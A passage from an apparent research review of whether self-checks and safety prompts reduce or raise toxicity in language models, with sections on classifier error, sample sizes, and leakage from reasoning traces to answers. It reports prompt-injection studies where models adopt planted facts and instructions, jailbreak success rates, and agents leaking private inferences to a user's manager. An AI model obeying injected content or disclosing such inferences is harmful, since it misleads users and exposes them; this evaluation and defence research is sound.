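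This is a form of safety self-supervision only for GPT-2 XL, which helped write its own training text. The researchers tested all the models on Toxigen statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, generating 25 continuations per prompt. The table gives Detoxify's toxicity probabilities after training at the lower of two learning rates.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 78% | 55% |
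| Falcon-7B | 60% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 55% |
| GPT-2 XL | 53% | 46% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 39% | 44% |

The chat version of Llama 2 was the cleanest of the five models at the start and the only one that got worse. On prompts about people with disabilities, which the hate speech in the first step hadn't covered, its rate rose from 26% to 30%. A second version of the training text, made with a looser limit on unlikely tokens, had almost the same effect. All five models ended between 42% and 55%, which is consistent with fixed repair and spoil rates, since those would move every model towards a common level.

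Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on GPT-2's writing probably undid some of its earlier training in how to talk to users, which would be a more ordinary explanation for its rise in toxicity. Its accuracy on exam questions fell from 43.4% to 34.6%. Plain text from GPT-2 XL, written without the toxic twin, raised its toxicity on the disability prompts even more, to 33%. At a learning rate five times higher, the same detoxifying text cut that figure to 13%, so the rise wasn't inevitable. A model that produces something toxic for 39% of prompts, even given 25 chances at each, is also not clean in the sense that matters here.

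In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) test the effect of adding a second defence to a model that already has one. Their method uses the model's own toxic continuations to find the directions in its internal activations that most affect the toxic words, then removes part of each activation along those directions while the model writes. GPT-2 Medium had a mean toxicity of 54.25% without any defence and 24.49% after an earlier method called DeTox. Adding the new method left it effectively unchanged, at 24.61%.

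The lack of benefit seems to have more to do with GPT-2 Medium, the smallest model tested, than with how little toxicity the defence had left to remove. The defence barely helped the untreated GPT-2 Medium either, lowering its toxicity from 54.25% to 53.93%. But it lowered the toxicity of a version of Mistral-7B from 24.64% to 21.24%, even though that model had already been treated with another method.

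### Whether warnings backfire

If mentioning toxicity makes a model more likely to produce it, a warning should make the output somewhat more toxic even when the model doesn't review a draft. Lu and colleagues tested this with two safety preprompts, which are instructions placed before the text the model has to continue. The short one was a request for respectful, neutral and safe text without harmful or biased content. The long one listed many more things to avoid, including racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous and illegal content.

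The next table also gives toxicity probability, but as scored by Perspective. The first three columns of figures cover the main prompt groups, and the last three cover the prompts about disability.

| Model | Main: none | Main: short | Main: long | Disability: none | Disability: short | Disability: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 68% | 52% | 60% | 67% | 47% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 44% | 42% | 43% | 35% | 32% | 33% |
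| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 42% | 41% | 27% | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 39% | 45% | 26% | 25% | 31% |

Only OPT-6.7B clearly benefited. The long preprompt made GPT-2 XL more toxic on both sets of prompts, and both preprompts made Llama 2 7B more toxic on the disability prompts, though some of these differences barely exceed the variation between repeated runs. The long preprompt never clearly beat the short one, and for OPT-6.7B and GPT-2 XL it was worse. One would expect this if a longer list of forbidden things made a model more likely to produce them.

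This evidence is limited for two reasons. The preprompts differ in length as well as in what they name. More importantly, all four models had learned only to continue text, not to follow instructions, and Lu and colleagues suspected that such models can't make much sense of a preprompt. They therefore tried the same preprompts on Llama 2 7B Chat, which does follow instructions. The warning made little difference on the disability prompts, where the model's rate was 26% without a preprompt, 27% with the short one and 26% with the long one.

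Results from newer models are more favourable to warnings. Kini and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models and reasoning models the same toxic openings under a neutral system prompt and under one that prohibits toxic content. Some of the reasoning models had learned from written reasoning traces and others through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning, such as correct answers. The figures are average toxicity scores for the final answers, without the traces.

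| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt that prohibits toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.72% | 13.46% |
| Reasoning, trained with GRPO | 31.37% | 20.89% |
| Reasoning, trained on traces | 41.93% | 40.89% |

Prohibiting toxicity lowered it in all three groups. This is good evidence against the idea that mentioning toxicity generally backfires in models that follow instructions. It isn't conclusive, because a group's average can fall even if one model in it gets worse, and because toxic openings leave plenty of toxicity to reduce.

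The big increases are between the rows and come from training models to reason, not from a safety defence. They still point to an indirect risk, because a developer might turn a well-behaved model into a reasoning model partly so that it can check itself, and the training could raise toxicity by more than the checks remove. The training could also make the model less responsive to a warning. The prohibition removed about a quarter of the toxicity from the instruction-tuned models, but only about 2% from the models trained on traces.

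### Backfire in tests of other problems

The clearest reports of self-checking making a model's output worse concern false or manipulated content, not abusive language. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tests injected content, including false facts, preferences, instructions and personas, and uses a judge model to decide whether each answer adopted it. The table shows how often answers adopted the injected content with and without the self-reflection instruction.

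| Model | Runs per condition | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 100% | 55% |

The increase in Claude Sonnet 4 was two runs, from 14 out of 20 to 16, and a gap that small would often arise by chance. The 100 runs on GPT-4o-mini repeat four scenarios 25 times each. Under six of the seven conditions tested on that model, the rate was exactly 25%, 50% or 75%. This suggests that repeats of a scenario nearly always gave the same result, so the effective sample is closer to four than to 100. It is therefore believable that self-checking didn't help GPT-4o-mini in those scenarios, but the harm to Claude Sonnet 4 is not yet established. None of the four models was close to clean to begin with.

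The paper's explanation for the increase is that checking gives the model another opportunity to reaffirm the injected instruction. A separate experiment on eight models fits this explanation. In it, a fresh call to the same model did the checking without access to the contaminated conversation, and adoption of the injected content fell in all eight, by between 20% and 79%. For GPT-4o-mini, which had not benefited from reflecting within the conversation, adoption fell from 50% to 25%. The two experiments had different baselines, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the checker's access to the conversation seems to matter.

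With the checker separated from the conversation, 15% to 50% of the answers still contained injected content. External validation, which used other models and reference answers, left injected content in 10% or less of answers for seven of the eight models. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from using the same model as both writer and checker. The result could differ for toxicity, because a model can recognise an insult without a reference answer but can't tell from general knowledge that a preference for Python was planted.

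Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, found a larger effect with prompts that told models to think first and verify everything. In one part of the study, Aydin planted false claims in the conversation, such as that someone had found a way to reverse SHA-256, a hash function designed to be irreversible. Each of seven models answered questions on five topics, 30 times per topic, with and without a reminder to verify. With the reminder, the share of false claims that appeared in the answers rose in six models and stayed the same in the other. In GPT-4.1-nano, it rose from 56.7% to 78.7%.

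The worst case was a Mistral model, for which Aydin reports an increase of 135%. The paper gives two pairs of figures for this increase, 30.3% to 71.2% and 40% to 88%, but only the first pair matches 135%.

A more serious problem is that the study may have counted corrections as echoes. It measured the proportion of planted claims that the model "echoed" in its answer. A model that has just read a reminder to verify might well write that SHA-256 has not been shown to be reversible, and a simple count could treat that as an echo. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, a keyword detector had a false-positive rate of 83% on factual scenarios, largely because it flagged answers that named the false claim in order to correct it. Unless Aydin's measure excluded such answers, some of the apparent backfire may be the model correcting false claims, as the reminder intended.

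Aydin's explanation is that the models were told to verify but had no means of doing so, and that the instruction became a competing goal. If that is right, self-checks for toxicity should be safer, because the evidence is in the draft. The other results also suggest that the effect depends heavily on the task. The prompts cut the adoption of false identities by at least 90% in every model. Invented citations, which are hallucinations in the usual sense, became less common in five models and were unchanged in the other two. On emotionally loaded questions, the effect ranged from a 96% improvement in Kimi K2 to a 70% deterioration in the Mistral model. Developers therefore can't assume that a check that works for one model or problem will be harmless for another.

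### Models that have seen only clean text

Removing toxic material from a model's early training data can make the model cleaner, but may also leave it less able to recognise or handle such material later. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety from 0, the safest, to 5, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. All the models then had ordinary instruction training that included safety examples.

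Models with standard and safety-focused pretraining looked about equally safe at that point. Differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken safety training. The table gives attack success rates after this fine-tuning. Each of the last three rows adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
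| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With moderately unsafe text, rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| With educational texts on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model five percentage points worse than training on all the text. Maini and colleagues think that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The comparison can't fully confirm this, because the strict filter also removed a lot of factual text on sensitive subjects, which may have contributed to the result. Still, models became safer when trained on added rewritten texts that discuss harmful things at length in order to explain or refuse them. That improvement is hard to explain if exposure to toxic content is always bad for a model.

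These results measure compliance with harmful requests, and a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the rewriting, so they provide little evidence about whether a self-check at answering time would make a reply more toxic. But they weaken the case that a model should never write safety examples that mention the behavior they are meant to prevent.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 study, examined how filtering training data affects a model's internal representations. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the researchers trained a small model, Olmo-1B, on C4, a collection of filtered web text, mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for offensive posts. In models trained only on clean data, the internal representation of toxic ideas was diffuse and overlapped with other concepts. Adding toxic text made it more distinct, which should make it easier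 for a later detoxification method to suppress without disturbing anything else.

It should also be easier for the model to use when judging its own drafts. A model that is clean because its developers filtered its training data may have only a vague grasp of what counts as abuse. It could then miss the few toxic drafts it writes and object to harmless ones, which would mean a low repair rate and more unnecessary rewrites of clean answers. Neither study tried a self-check on its filtered models, so this is a conjecture, but it is a reason to doubt that the cleanest models will also be the best at checking themselves.

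## Whether a rise from near zero is real or a scoring error

A defence that repairs 80% of toxic answers but makes 1% of clean ones toxic raises a model's share of toxic answers from 0.5% to 1.1%. Classifier errors can produce almost the same rise even when the defence makes no answer more toxic.

### When the classifier's mistakes change

Suppose 0.2% of a model's answers are toxic with or without a self-check, and the classifier catches 90% of them. The classifier also wrongly flags 0.3% of clean answers without the check. This rises to 1.0% with the check because the model names the abuse it declines to use in some revised answers.

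| Share of all answers | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Toxic and flagged | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Clean but flagged | 0.30% | 1.00% |
| Measured toxicity | 0.48% | 1.18% |

If *t* is the true rate, *c* the share of toxic text that the classifier catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the measured rate is:

*m* = *tc* + (1 − *t*)*f*

In a clean model *t* is tiny, so *m* depends mostly on *f*. Researchers can calculate the true rate with *t* = (*m* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*), but only if they measure *f* again on the revised answers. Using the old 0.3% here would give a true rate of about 1.0%, which is five times too high.

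A jump of this size in *f* is plausible. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on expert-written rebuttals of hateful statements. These rebuttals often repeat some of the original wording. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of them, and GPT-4 about 9%. At the 20% rate, only about 3.6% of revised answers would have to name the abuse for *f* to rise from 0.3% to 1.0%. Rebuttals of hate speech are probably harder to classify than an apology for a late parcel, so the share needed may be higher.

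*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) uses a simple check for this problem. It deletes quoted passages, replaces common slurs with the word "person", and scores the text again. If a rise in toxicity remained after these changes, quoted slurs couldn't explain it. A rise that disappeared would be harder to interpret, because the substitution also removes slurs that a reply uses rather than quotes.

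### False positives take over as models get cleaner

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human ratings before and after detoxification. They filtered a model's training data, filtered its outputs and steered its internal activations away from toxicity. With all three methods combined, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 44% to 1%.

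The human ratings also fell, so the improvement was real. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest treatments most were false positives. Mentions of identity were a common cause of these errors. When a model was trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of its continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues also note that cutting off a continuation after 20 tokens can leave a fragment of a harmless word that looks like an obscenity.

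Some of this would happen even if the classifier's error rates never changed. With the 90% detection rate and 0.3% false-positive rate used above, 94% of flagged outputs are truly toxic when 5% of all outputs are, but only 38% when 0.2% are. High Perspective scores also look more conclusive than they are because, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic. If that calibration held exactly, an answer scored 0.9 would have a less than 2% chance of being toxic if it came from a model that is toxic once in 500 answers.

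The choice of classifier can also favour one defence over another. Saglam and Kalogerias built a method that adjusts the numerical form of a prompt until Perspective scores the continuation below 0.5. On GPT-2 Large, the worst of three completions scored 0.156 on average with their method, compared with 0.209 for RAD, a rival method, at a setting with similar fluency. When they rescored the same completions with Detoxify, the averages were 0.114 for their method and 0.121 for RAD, so its lead shrank from 0.053 to 0.007.

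### Comparisons that change more than the defence

Sometimes the classifier changes between two measurements. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with Perspective in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The text was identical, but the number of prompts scored as toxic halved, and Perspective flagged 232 (0.3%) of the prompts it had previously passed.

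Such changes also affected published comparisons. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd in a ranking of 37 models from least to most toxic, as its measured share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. For one detoxification method, expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% months after publication. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend rescoring every text in a comparison.

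Nobody will be able to do this with Perspective once Jigsaw closes it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored a new answer.

Switching to a different set of prompts can also make toxicity appear to rise. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) replicated DExperts, a method that favours words preferred by a model trained on non-toxic comments over words preferred by a model trained on toxic ones. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, DExperts reduced GPT-2 Small's share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.0%. On Toxigen, which invites hateful stereotypes without slurs, 1.5% of continuations were toxic with DExperts.

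That isn't evidence that DExperts made anything worse. Surana and colleagues didn't run GPT-2 on Toxigen without the defence, so 1.5% could be a large improvement. They also allowed 30 tokens per continuation on Toxigen and 20 on the other test. The true rate may well be above 1.5%, because they scored everything with Perspective, which often misses implicit hate. The replication does show that a model can score zero on one kind of prompt and still produce toxic text on another.

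### How many outputs a test needs

Even with a perfect classifier, a clean model produces so few toxic answers that chance has a large effect on the count. Researchers usually want an 80% probability of detecting a real difference and a 5% probability of a false alarm when there is none. For two toxicity rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of outputs needed in each condition is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

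Telling 0.5% from 1.1% requires an *n* of about 3,500 outputs per condition, with about 17 toxic outputs in one condition and 38 in the other. With 1,000 outputs per condition, a study would miss the difference about two times in three. With 100, the defended model would have a one-in-three chance of producing no toxic outputs at all. The increase from 70% to 80% reported for Claude Sonnet 4 is much larger, but detecting it would still have required about 290 runs per condition, and it was measured with 20.

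These figures hold only if the outputs are independent. Sampling 25 answers to each of 140 prompts also gives 3,500 outputs, but answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in toxicity, so they provide less information than answers to 3,500 different prompts.

A larger sample does not correct classifier error. With 3,500 outputs per condition, the spurious rise from 0.48% to 1.18% would also be statistically significant.

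Some prompts are far more likely than others to draw toxic answers, so it is better to compare the same prompts before and after the defence, and better still to start from the same drafts. Pairing also shows how many answers changed in each direction, which the totals don't show. At the 80% and 1% rates, a defence applied to 3,500 drafts would repair about 14 toxic drafts and make about 35 clean ones toxic. If the defence had no overall effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

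Pairing saves little effort here, since the test would still need about 3,100 pairs. It saves more when a defence changes few answers. If the defence spoiled 0.6% of answers and repaired none, about 1,300 pairs would be enough.

Welbl and colleagues warn that comparing completions side by side can give too much weight to minor changes in text that was never toxic. A paired test should therefore count only answers that change from clean to toxic or from toxic to clean.

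### How the choice of score changes the size of a rise

Toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic output, makes small rates look much larger. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic output if each output is independently toxic with the same probability.

| Chance per output | 1 sample | 3 samples | 25 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 12% | 39% |
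| 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 22% | 63% |

If the chance that a single completion is toxic doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of getting at least one toxic completion rises by half a percentage point with one sample per prompt and by about ten points with 25. In experiments by Saglam and Kalogerias, GPT-2 Large gave at least one toxic completion for 63.9% of prompts with three samples and for 99.1% with 25. The extra samples account for only part of that increase, because the 25-sample test also used a higher temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random.

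Toxicity probability also depends on how the toxic outputs are spread over the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 50 has a 50% chance of getting a toxic answer each time and the rest have no chance. The average is still 1% per output, but 25 samples per prompt would find toxicity for only about 2% of prompts, compared with 22% if every prompt had a 1% chance. A defence that spread the same number of toxic answers over more prompts would therefore seem to make the model much worse.

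Different measures can rank two defences in opposite orders. Saglam and Kalogerias found that the DeStein method had a lower average worst score than theirs (0.116 against 0.156), but left at least one toxic completion for 6.2% of prompts, compared with 0.3% for theirs. Their method stops as soon as a score falls below 0.5, so it leaves many completions with middling scores and very few above 0.5.

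If a model sends one reply to each request, the share of toxic outputs is the most useful main measure, because it is the rate at which users receive toxic replies.

### Why researchers seldom test clean models

Saglam and Kalogerias used only the 1,199 "challenging" prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* because toxicity on the others was already low. Hard prompts make improvements easier to detect, as they argue, but make it harder to detect when a defence turns non-toxic completions toxic. GPT-2 Large had already produced something toxic for 64% of those prompts, so this could happen on only the remaining 36%. They also ran two benchmarks with low starting toxicity, but the summary scores don't separate completions that became non-toxic from those that became toxic.

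Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with attack success rates in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*. They describe Qwen3-8B as near saturation on several attacks, so a further defence could bring little visible gain.

It could still do visible damage, and their own results include some. In one attack, the attacker supplies the first ten tokens of a harmful answer. To judge from the percentages, it succeeded on 9 of 330 requests when Qwen3-8B had no defence, and the results changed as follows:

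| Defence | Successful attacks out of 330 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| SafeDecoding, which blends in predictions from a copy of the model fine-tuned for safety | 39 |
| Paraphrasing the request | 24 |
| Self-Reminder, which prompts the model to watch for harm | 2 |
| Self-Exam, which has the model re-examine its answer | 3 |

The increases under SafeDecoding and paraphrasing are too large to be due to chance. The two self-checks made this well-behaved model slightly safer. This is evidence against the idea that self-checks generally backfire when the starting rate is near zero, although the test measured compliance with harmful requests, not abusive language. In another test by Shen and colleagues, Self-Reminder raised successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from about 4 in 50 to 7 in 50, but that difference is too small to show whether the effect is real.

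A rise of about half a percentage point can be worth measuring when a service sends many replies. If the share of toxic replies rises from 0.5% to 1.1%, a service that sends a million replies a day will send 6,000 more toxic ones daily, while a shop that sends 200 will send about one more.

The number of scoring errors also grows with scale. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues. If nearly all of those texts were clean, a false-positive rate of 1.0% instead of 0.3% would produce about 3.5 million more false alarms a day. A large provider can easily collect enough outputs for a test, but it still needs people to check what the classifier flags.

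### A decisive test

A test could settle the question for a particular model and self-check as follows:

1. Collect about 5,000 different, ordinary prompts, such as messages to a shop, and save one draft answer to each from a clean model.
2. Ask the model to check each draft for abuse and revise it.
3. As a control, give it the same draft with an instruction of equal length that doesn't mention safety, such as a request to improve spelling and clarity. Allow the same amount of text for the review.
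4. Score the drafts and both sets of revisions together, using an open classifier with a fixed version.
5. Show human raters every pair in which the draft and its revision fall on opposite sides of the threshold, without revealing which is which or what the instruction was.
6. For each instruction, count the answers that the raters consider repaired and those they consider spoiled.

The human work would be manageable, with about 130 pairs to rate for the self-check if it had the repair, spoil and classifier error rates used above. Raters should judge separately whether a reply contains abuse and whether it uses the abuse or only mentions it, as the reply in the parcel case did.

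Several people should rate each pair, because their judgements vary. Welbl and colleagues used at least three raters per text and measured their agreement at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Raters should also see some pairs that score below the usual threshold, especially if the classifier tends to miss implicit hate.

The spelling review serves as a control because any rewrite gives the model another chance to write something toxic. If it spoiled as many answers as the safety check, rewriting itself would be the cause. If the safety check spoiled clearly more, the likely cause would be its references to abuse. Matching the lengths avoids the ambiguity in the preprompt results from Lu and colleagues. With the control, the test needs more than 3,500 prompts, because distinguishing a spoil rate of 1.0% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700.

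Finding no spoiled answers in 5,000 would also be informative, because the spoil rate would then very probably be below 0.06%. If the check also repaired 80% of toxic drafts, it could increase toxicity only in a model that gave fewer than about one toxic reply in 1,300 without it.

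## How leakage from reasoning is measured

Researchers can show that a self-check makes a model's replies more toxic by counting the answers that turn toxic, but this count doesn't show whether the toxic words came from the model's reasoning. To find out, they have to score the reasoning trace and the final answer separately, then compare the two for each output. Most researchers who have done this were studying harmful requests or personal data, so their measures need some adapting for abusive language.

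### Four kinds of output

Every output belongs in one of four cells. In privacy research, "bad" means that the text discloses something confidential.

| | Bad answer | Clean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad trace | *A*: carry-over | *B*: trace-only exposure |
| Clean trace | *C*: answer-only harm | *D*: clean throughout |

If *N* is the total number of outputs, the main measures are:

- The carry-over rate is *A*/(*A* + *B*), the share of bad traces that precede a bad answer.
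- The rate of trace-only exposure is *B*/*N*.
- The rate of answer-only harm is *C*/*N*.
- Total exposure is (*A* + *B* + *C*)/*N*, the share of outputs with bad content in either place.
- The relative risk is *A*/(*A* + *B*) divided by *C*/(*C* + *D*). It shows how many times more often a bad answer follows a bad trace than a clean one.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for all four cells. The paper studies Tools Orchestration Privacy Risk (TOP-R), in which an assistant combines harmless-looking results from several tools and discloses a private conclusion that nobody asked for. In the paper's example, an employee asks for a weekly expense report. A restaurant charge, a calendar entry, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses together suggest that the employee is looking for another job, and the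 assistant includes this in the report to the employee's manager.

The researchers gave 1,000 invented tasks of this kind to each of four models with reasoning switched on: Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A text counted as a leak if it stated or clearly implied the private conclusion.

| | Answer leaks | Answer doesn't leak |
|---|---|---|
| Trace leaks | 2,855 | 440 |
| Trace doesn't leak | 402 | 303 |

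The carry-over rate is 87%, meaning that 87% of leaking traces were followed by a leaking answer. Only the trace leaked in 11% of outputs, only the answer leaked in 10%, and at least one of them leaked in 92%. After a clean trace, 57% of answers still leaked, so an answer was only about 1.5 times as likely to leak after a leaking trace as after a clean one (the relative risk).

The same four models leaked in 89.4% of their answers with reasoning off and 81.4% with it on, so reasoning made the answers somewhat safer. But for anyone who can also read the reasoning traces, total exposure was 92%, slightly worse than with reasoning off.

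### Why a high carry-over rate doesn't show causation

The carry-over rate of 87% does not show that leaks usually pass from the trace to the answer, because 81% of all answers leaked. If leaks in the trace and the answer were unrelated, the expected carry-over rate would be 81%, or about 2,683 cases. The actual number was only 172 higher.

A high relative risk also wouldn't settle whether the trace affects the answer, because some prompts make both worse. Suppose the trace has no effect on the answer, and half the prompts in a test are mild while the other half are provocative. Mild prompts produce a bad trace 10% of the time and a bad answer 10% of the time, and for provocative prompts both rates are 90%. Across the whole test, a bad answer would follow 82% of bad traces and 18% of clean ones, for a relative risk of 4.6.

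Researchers can remove this effect by sampling many outputs for each prompt and comparing only those that share a prompt. Even then, the bad content in the trace may not be what causes a harmful answer. A model that starts its reasoning by deciding to comply may then write both a harmful plan and a harmful answer, and deleting the plan might not change the answer. Only experiments that alter the trace can show whether its content affects the answer.

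Averaging across models can also hide differences between trace and answer leakage. In the TOP-R tests, the average leakage rates were almost the same, at 82.4% for traces and 81.4% for answers, but individual models differed in opposite directions. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked in 67.7% of its traces and 80.8% of its answers, so at least 131 of its 1,000 outputs were cases of answer-only harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked in 90.4% of its traces and 79.3% of its answers, so at least 111 of its outputs were cases of trace-only exposure.

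Scoring errors also matter more here than for a single rate. One language model judged the TOP-R outputs and another reviewed its decisions. When people checked a 30% sample, they agreed with the judgements of completion and leakage 90.3% of the time. If the final labels were wrong for a random 10% of traces and 10% of answers, 18% of outputs would appear mismatched even if every trace truly matched its answer. The observed figure was 21%. At those error rates, about half of the 705 traces labelled clean would actually be leaks. The 57% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how often a leaking answer follows a truly clean trace, and the true relative risk could be well above 1.5.

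### Scoring severity

A yes-or-no table treats a mild breach and a grave one alike. In *Chain of Risk*, Li and colleagues score every trace and every answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical) on each of twenty principles. Two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, do the scoring, and the researchers average their scores. They then calculate two summaries for each text:

- *H* is the mean score over the twenty principles.
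- *M* is the highest score on any one principle. A text counts as harmful if *M* is at least 4.

The severity gap is *H* for the trace minus *H* for the answer, so it is positive when the trace is worse.

The researchers tested 15 models on the same 41,000 prompts, which came from seven public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and real conversations. The average severity gap was positive for all 15 models, but it was always tiny. These are seven of them:

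| Model | Severity gap | Trace-only exposure | Answer-only harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 0.0278 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0219 | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 0.0208 | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0178 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0083 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0049 | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0.0017 | 0.16% | 0.26% |

Because *H* averages twenty scores, a gap of 0.0278 means the trace's total score was about half a point higher than the answer's. That is equivalent to one principle scoring one point higher in about every second output. For Gemini Flash 3, the equivalent would be about one output in thirty.

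Most of this difference comes from mild content. GPT-OSS-20B had the second-largest gap, yet trace-only exposure occurred in only about eight of its 41,000 outputs. In six of the 15 models, answer-only harm was more common than trace-only exposure. In one such case, a prompt asked GLM-Z1-9B to list recipes that could exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*. Its trace discussed the game's setting and sorted possible recipes into categories, and its answer included instructions for making a Molotov cocktail and a pipe bomb.

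If traces and answers were equally severe, the probability that all 15 gaps would be positive is less than 1 in 30,000. However, a judge that scores longer texts slightly higher would produce the same pattern, since a long trace contains more to object to. A gap of a few thousandths of a point is too small to rule out that explanation.

To validate the judges, three people scored 80 traces and answers on all twenty principles, which gave 1,600 scores per person. In the table, a correlation or kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and measures only agreement on whether a score is 4 or more.

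| | Judge and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of trace scores | 0.799 | 0.742 |
| Correlation of answer scores | 0.820 | 0.780 |
| Kappa for traces | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Kappa for answers | 0.741 | 0.683 |

The judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, though traces were harder than answers for both to score. But Li and colleagues balanced this sample across the kinds of failure, while in the main test trace-only exposure was below 1% for 13 of the 15 models. A judge that does well on a balanced sample can still raise enough false alarms to account for many of these rare cases. Some differences between trace and answer will also be small, since a trace scored 3.5 with an answer scored 4 counts as answer-only harm.

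A second set of 2,000 prompts from the same sources allows a rough estimate of carry-over from traces to answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B produced 551 harmful traces and 587 harmful answers on this set. If trace-only exposure was as common in this set as in the main test, about 94% of the harmful traces preceded a harmful answer, compared with about 5% of the clean traces. The relative risk would be about 20, compared with 1.5 in the TOP-R tests. Much of that difference probably comes from the prompts, because every TOP-R task invited the same kind of leak, while this set mixed outright requests for harm with ordinary conversation.

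These figures are also weak evidence that the same content carried over. A trace that breaks the law and an answer that insults someone would count as carry-over, because *M* can come from a different principle in each. The TOP-R measure is stricter because it checks both the trace and the answer for one particular conclusion.

### When the answer is worse than the trace

In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on harmful requests from AdvBench with a jailbreak called DRA, which disguises a request and gets the model to reconstruct it. On average, the traces scored 3.28 out of 5 for harmfulness and the answers scored 4.19. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the gap was much smaller, and the same model's traces were worse than its answers.

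The two results are compatible because they come from different prompts. A test whose prompts are mostly refused will tend to find worse traces than answers, because a model often discusses the harm in its trace before refusing. A test of successful jailbreaks will tend to find worse answers, because the trace may consist of technical planning, with the usable instructions appearing only in the answer.

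Xu and colleagues describe the trace as seeming cautious, but with an average score of 3.28, the traces are far from harmless. In many of these outputs, harm in the trace may have carried over to the answer and become more severe, and few may have harm only in the answer. Average scores for the two stages can't settle this because they don't match each trace to its answer. The researchers also conclude that monitoring only final answers can miss risk, but in this example, someone who monitored only the traces would have underestimated the harm.

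Their tests also show that the results depend heavily on the definition of a bad answer. They counted an attack as successful if the output lacked signs of refusal or redirection to something safer. By that standard, a jailbreak called DarkCite succeeded in 82% of Qwen3-Thinking's answers on AdvBench, yet those answers had an average harmfulness score of 1.00, the lowest possible. A four-cell table based on refusals would therefore look very different from one based on the content of the answers.

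### Locating harm within a trace

A single score for a trace doesn't show whether the harm fills it or takes up one sentence. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, used GPT-4o to divide each trace into short passages and label what each one does, such as inferring the user's intent, flagging a breach of rules or giving harmful content. They tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests and measured ten dimensions:

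| Part | Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Risk density | Share of tokens in directly harmful passages |
| Trace | Defence density | Share of tokens that flag a breach or turn to a safe alternative |
| Trace | Intention awareness | Whether the model considers the user's intent before turning to a safe alternative |
| Trace | Safe strategy conversion | How closely a safe alternative resembles the original request |
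| Answer | Lack of refusal | Whether the answer contains no explicit refusal |
| Answer | Risk level | Potential harm, from 0 to 3 |
| Answer | Execution level | How practical the content is, from 0 to 3 |
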